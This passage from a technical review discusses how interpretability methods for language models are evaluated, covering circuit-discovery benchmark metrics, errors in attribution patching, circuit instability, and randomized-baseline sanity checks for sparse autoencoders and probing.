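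GIM also corrects double counting when a model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For $(4x)(5x)$ at $x = 3$, the product is 180, but gradient times input gives 360, so GIM halves the gradient. GIM's third change is to treat the rescaling of activations between layers as constant.

Averaged over eleven combinations of task and model, CPR is 0.27 for random rankings, 0.93 for EAP, 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs and 2.13 for GIM. The saliency literature lacks this kind of steady improvement. On CMD, however, Edin and colleagues found that GIM was only comparable to EAP-IG.

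RelP, the method used in the neuron experiment, adapts rules from the 2015 saliency method LRP. It replaces a model's nonlinear steps with linear ones during a single backward pass. Arora and colleagues report that RelP performed best among attribution methods on MIB.

EAP-IG's advantage also held on a task outside the benchmark. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) studied how an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's estimate toward it. EAP-IG beat EAP in seven of eight comparisons, and edge-ranking methods always beat their node-ranking counterparts.

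### CPR and CMD choose different winners

Arad and colleagues conclude that the shared task had no clear winner, because the best method depends on the metric. Some disagreement is intended, since the two scores were designed for different goals. But a high CPR is easy to misread, because a circuit that behaves exactly like the model at every size scores 1. GIM's 2.13 therefore means that its circuits favor the right answer far more strongly than the model does. In the two IOI columns above, UGS has CPRs of 0.97 and 0.98, almost exactly what a perfect copy would score, yet it ranks well below EAP-IG on this metric.

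A method's two scores can even describe different circuits. For any one set of circuits,

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk \;\ge\; \left|\int_0^1 \big(1-f(C_k)\big)\,dk\right| = |1-\mathrm{CPR}|.$$

MIB computes CPR and CMD on different circuits. It ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR, which leaves out harmful edges, and by absolute values for CMD, which includes them. On IOI with Gemma, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. If both metrics used the CPR circuits, the CMD would be at least 2.20. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM gains on CPR because it better separates helpful edges from harmful ones, which is useful but isn't the same as reproducing the model more accurately.

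Owusu and colleagues limit faithfulness to the range from 0 to 1 before computing CPR, to avoid scores above 1. With that limit, CPR is 1 minus CMD for the same circuits, so their CPR values aren't comparable with MIB's.

CMD, by contrast, leaves little room for improvement on the easier tasks. EAP-IG-inputs already scores between 0.01 and 0.04 on IOI with all four models. With Qwen on the multiple-choice questions, its CMD falls from 0.08 on the public test set to 0.05 on the private one, and each set has only 50 questions. That change is larger than the gap between EAP-IG-inputs and Hybrid-ens on the private set. Mondorf and colleagues also say they couldn't precisely reproduce the public baselines.

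Both scores test only whether a circuit is enough to produce the behavior. *Slaying the Hydra* adds a test called "kill", the counterpart of a deletion test, which disables the circuit and leaves the rest of the model intact. A circuit can have high faithfulness and a low kill score if other components can compensate for its loss.

### Unstable circuits and inaccurate estimates

A method can have a good average score and still find different circuits when the prompts are resampled. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the prompts 100 times and used EAP-IG to search for a circuit each time. They measured the overlap between each pair of circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. The average overlap was 0.56, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit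 stable.

Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2, the exact effect of an edge typically varied across prompts by about half its average size. EAP's estimates often varied by more than their average size.

Changing the search settings had a larger effect. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the overlap with a typical circuit fell as low as 0.07 on IOI. That figure means little by itself, because the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of the prompts. Unfaithful circuits have no particular reason to resemble one another. The results are more troubling for a task about choosing a later year, where six of the seven settings produced circuits with nearly the same error, 19% or 20%, but their overlap with the typical circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. Faithfulness scores can't be used to decide which of these circuits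 to believe. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) formally defines this situation as strong circuit non-uniqueness, in which two circuits with little overlap are both faithful within the same tolerance.

The estimates behind the rankings can also be wrong. In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), Zhang and Wang compare attribution patching with the exact effect of replacing each component. If $M$ is the output as a function of one activation $a$, and the replacement changes $a$ by $\delta$, then

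$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T}H\delta + \text{smaller terms},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. For $M = a^2$, moving from 1 to 2 changes the output by 3, but attribution patching estimates 2. The second term supplies the missing 1. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, which the curvature at the component itself hardly predicts.

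For the five components with the largest true effects, the error, as a share of the range of effects, was 20% on IOI with Llama-3.1 8B and 53% when the same model recalled facts. Adding the second term in five small steps reduced the IOI error to 4%, but the error for facts only to 49%. With the same amount of compute, the correction usually did about as well as Integrated Gradients on smaller models. On the largest models, running Integrated Gradients separately for each attention head would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task.

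GIM, which leads on CPR, was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks in this test. On IOI with GPT-2, its error was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching. This doesn't show that GIM is a bad method, because the test treats the effect of replacing one component as the truth, while GIM deliberately estimates what happens when several redundant components change together. Edin and colleagues argue for the joint effect with the example of two soldiers who both shoot a prisoner. Either shot alone would kill, so neither soldier has an individual effect. They accept that the right choice depends on the causal question, but MIB's scores don't specify that question for a single component.

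Even a circuit with perfect scores on both metrics would be only a list of components. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that MIB and similar benchmarks evaluate where a circuit is, while explaining what its components do still largely requires human analysis. The saliency maps in the fox experiment had the same limitation.

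## Randomized baselines for sparse autoencoders and other internal explanations

A circuit is easier to understand if a person can say what each part represents. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for better parts. MIB had already raised doubts about whether SAE features improve on neurons. Tests with random networks then raised a more basic doubt about whether the scores researchers use to judge SAEs show that the features reflect anything the language model learned.

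### How an SAE works and how researchers score it

An SAE reads a language model's activations at one layer, $x$, and rewrites them in two steps:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list, $z$, and the function $\sigma$ sets nearly all the entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry is a feature. The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction per active feature. Training reduces the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while keeping few features active. A typical SAE for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 features and uses about 160 of them at a time to rebuild 2,304 numbers.

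Researchers mainly use four kinds of score:

- *Reconstruction.* Explained variance is 1 if $\hat{x}$ always equals $x$, and 0 if it is no better than the average activation.
- *Automated interpretability.* One language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description. Another uses the description to predict which other passages activate the feature.
- *Sparse probing.* Researchers pick the feature, or the few features, that best separate examples with and without a concept, and measure how accurately a simple classifier can detect the concept from them.
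- *Causal editing.* In the RAVEL test, researchers copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Ideally the model then places Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

### SAEs trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with four alternatives:

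- *Fully re-randomized.* Random numbers replace every weight, with the same mean and variance as in each trained weight matrix.
- *Re-randomized except for the embeddings.* The model keeps the trained vectors that represent each token (a word or part of a word).
- *Step 0.* The model has the weights it started with before training.
- *Control.* The trained model receives a new random vector each time a token appears, so even repeated words have nothing in common.

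For each SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them. They then gave the same model passages with some words marked and had it judge from the description whether those words activated the feature. On the largest Pythia model, the resulting interpretability scores for the trained model and the three random ones overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction scores for the random models were also generally closer to those of the trained model than to those of the control. Interpretability scores separated trained from random models better when the models were small.

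A random network can preserve much of the structure of its input. If sparse features $z$ produce the input through $x = Dz$, a layer with random weights $W$ produces $Wx = (WD)z$, which contains the same features in new directions. In small simulations, random networks with ReLUs also kept the sparse structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it. An SAE may therefore describe a random model's activations correctly, even though none of their structure came from training. Yona and Greenfeld had made a similar point about saliency maps.

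Heap and colleagues did find that features from trained and random models differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, which suggests more abstract features, while in random models it was usually smaller and did not grow in this way. They conclude that a high average interpretability score doesn't prove that an SAE has found learned computations. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from a trained model than from a random one.

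In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, people who work on SAEs accepted the results but blamed the scoring. They argued that features that respond to a single token are the easiest to describe and predict, and that random models still have them. The examples that Heap and colleagues published support this reply, since all nine from the random models respond to one word or fragment, such as "trainers" or "Stark". One commenter added that Anthropic had trained SAEs on a randomized one-layer model in 2023 and found many single-token features, but could make little sense of the others.

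The reply defends SAEs but not the average score, which counts a feature for "trainers" as much as one for an abstract idea. The score also seems insensitive to SAE quality. On a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, very small SAEs reconstructed activations clearly worse than standard ones but had similar interpretability scores.

### Random parts inside the SAE

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs with the correct number of features and the correct number active in each activation.

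When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovery percentages somewhat exaggerate the gap between variance explained and features recovered, because they count every feature equally. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE that found only those could explain much of the variance.

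That explanation doesn't apply to a second experiment, in which all features were equally common. The same three designs still explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK found 99.9% of them, so it was possible to recover the features. The wrong directions can explain much of the variance because there are so many to choose from. The best of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about a third with any given vector, so it accounts for about a ninth of that vector's squared length. Twenty well-chosen directions can together account for most of it.

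Better reconstruction can come with less reliable features in real models. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with 128 active features instead of 32. Reconstruction improved, but the chance that a rare feature stayed active on a paraphrase of the text fell from 0.645 to 0.497.

For real language models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues built three partly random SAEs. The *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change. The *soft-frozen decoder* can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The *frozen encoder* keeps its random encoder weights, but training can still change when each feature switches on and what it adds to the reconstruction.

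In their headline comparison, partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, while trained SAEs scored 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72. The partly random SAEs' probing and editing scores came from different baselines. The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For the frozen decoder and frozen encoder, it uses the better of two random starting points.

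| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing result is the most worrying, since chance is 0.5 and the frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE with a single feature. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionary size explains this, because a few of the tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by luck, and the test selects those. Still, across the two language models and three layers they tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

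The editing scores should be compared with a different baseline, an edit that changes nothing. It would score about 0.5, because it would never alter the target fact and would always preserve the others. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is barely above that. On the other two layers, the test can't separate good SAEs from bad ones. Every SAE, including the trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One frozen SAE explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for its trained counterpart.

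The soft-frozen decoder did match the trained SAE at editing, but it is much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a decoder has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a direction that points partly toward a real feature may be good enough for editing, and the encoder is free to learn as well. When they raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.681, but that minimum still allows a similarity of 0.31 to another direction.

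The experiments show that high scores are weak evidence of learned features. This is clearer for probing and reconstruction than for editing. Korznikov and colleagues say their findings criticize the evaluation methods and are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap on each metric.

### How far the SAE metrics can be trusted

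David Chanin, who helped develop the SAEBench collection of metrics, has since audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He found that two single runs of one-feature probing must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder above is 0.029. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but it is still hard to tell whether a gap this small reflects a modest real advantage or none.

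Two other metrics, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), failed more badly. Both score an SAE by deleting features and checking which classifiers lose accuracy. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. On artificial data, SCR also ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones.

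Sparse probing did better. For concepts that the SAEs had room to learn, its correlation with how well they recovered the true directions ranged from 0.48 to 0.87. Probing scores are therefore useful for comparing very different SAEs, but less useful for evaluating the small design changes that most papers propose. Different metrics ranked four similar SAEs in nearly unrelated orders, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for four very different SAEs.

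### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" brain regions with a standard analysis. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because saliency maps, SAEs and circuit searches can all return plausible explanations of random networks.

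Its proposal is to treat an explanation as an estimate. An explanation $e$ should answer some set of questions $q$ about a network, such as what happens if someone disables a certain component. Its error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer implied by } e)\big],$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. Researchers should say which questions they mean, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. They should also report how uncertain the result is. The proposal distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail:

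- *Estimation error.* The result depends on the sample or the random seed, as when resampled prompts give a different circuit.
- *Misspecification.* Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network poorly.
- *Non-identifiability.* Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *A mismatch between measurement and claim.* For example, a researcher shows that a classifier can read a concept from the activations, and reports that the network uses the concept.

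A test against random networks mainly addresses the last of these. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ randomized copies of the network and counts how many score at least as well as the real one:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random copies that score at least as well}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. *The Dead Salmons* illustrates the test with 100 randomized copies of BERT and classifiers that predict the sentiment of film reviews from the model's activations. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than on the randomized copies. The words alone indicate much of the sentiment, and random layers preserve that information.

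The test can also support a finding. Classifiers could partly predict the coordinates of places from the word embeddings of a small Pythia model. The predictions became less accurate after the embeddings passed through random layers. Predictions from the final layers of the trained model were significantly better than those from the random layers, so training had added to the geographic information already in the embeddings.

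Passing a randomized baseline shows only that the trained network differs from random ones, not that the explanation is right. Suppose a model computes an answer in two components, A and B, either of which is enough. A circuit containing only A reproduces the behavior, and so does one containing only B. Both could easily beat circuits from random networks, and preferring smaller circuits doesn't help choose between them. This is non-identifiability, and more data of the same kind won't resolve it. It can help to ask a different question, such as what happens when A is disabled in the intact model. Nothing changes, which contradicts the claim that A alone is responsible. If no available question separates the explanations, *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all of them.

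The paper also says that these practices need not take much compute. That is true for classifiers and many circuit methods, but less so for SAEs, because researchers have to train a new SAE for every random copy. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each SAE on one GPU, so 20 copies would take about ten days.

### Comparison with the saliency tests

Heap and colleagues modeled their check on the tests of Adebayo and colleagues. In both studies, structure in the input, such as the outline of a digit or a repeated word, survived randomization. Both also found that a finer measurement, such as the signs of the scores or the spread over tokens, revealed a difference between trained and randomized models that the usual presentation hid.

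But the SAE test supports a narrower conclusion than Adebayo and colleagues' test. They could compare two maps of the same image directly, so Guided Backprop's failure counted against the method itself. Features from two separately trained SAEs don't come in matching pairs, so Heap and colleagues compared average scores. Two SAEs can have the same average and entirely different features, so this result counts against the score rather than the SAEs. The frozen SAEs are closer to the random rankings in ROAR, because they randomize the explanation and leave the language model intact.

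Randomization checks also came sooner for SAEs than for saliency maps. Simonyan and colleagues published gradient maps in 2013, and the randomization tests followed in 2018. Anthropic ran a first check on SAEs in 2023, the year the method became popular for language models. But it covered only a one-layer model, and according to Heap and colleagues, its interpretability scores did separate trained from random weights. The problem became clear only in 2025, when Heap and colleagues tested larger models. Some newer work includes a random comparison from the start. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity of SAEs trained from different random seeds with that of random dictionaries. With limited training, SAEs could look fully trained judging by reconstruction while their similarity was within 1.5% of the random level.

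### SHAP applied to SAE features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) combined the two lines of research by using saliency methods to rank SAE features. They trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the features of a GPT-2 SAE, and scored each feature's contribution with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. They changed the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

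For a classifier with one hidden layer, the three methods agreed fairly well with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80). But their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and none predicted the direction of the effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

The low correlations don't necessarily mean that SHAP failed. SHAP explained the classifier, while the interventions measured GPT-2, which may use the same features differently. *The Dead Salmons* would call this a mismatch between measurement and claim. The linear classifier's plain weights predicted the direction of GPT-2's response better than SHAP did, with a correlation of 0.41, compared with −0.05 for SHAP.

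Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. The attribution methods identified the affected features fairly well when the edit added a clause expressing sentiment (a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance), but barely better than chance when it deleted the one word that carried the sentiment (0.52). This is probably because a deleted word's feature drops to zero, and most SAE features are at or near zero in the baseline too. Methods that multiply by the difference from the baseline then attribute almost nothing to the feature. Gradient times input misses a black ball on a white background for the same reason.
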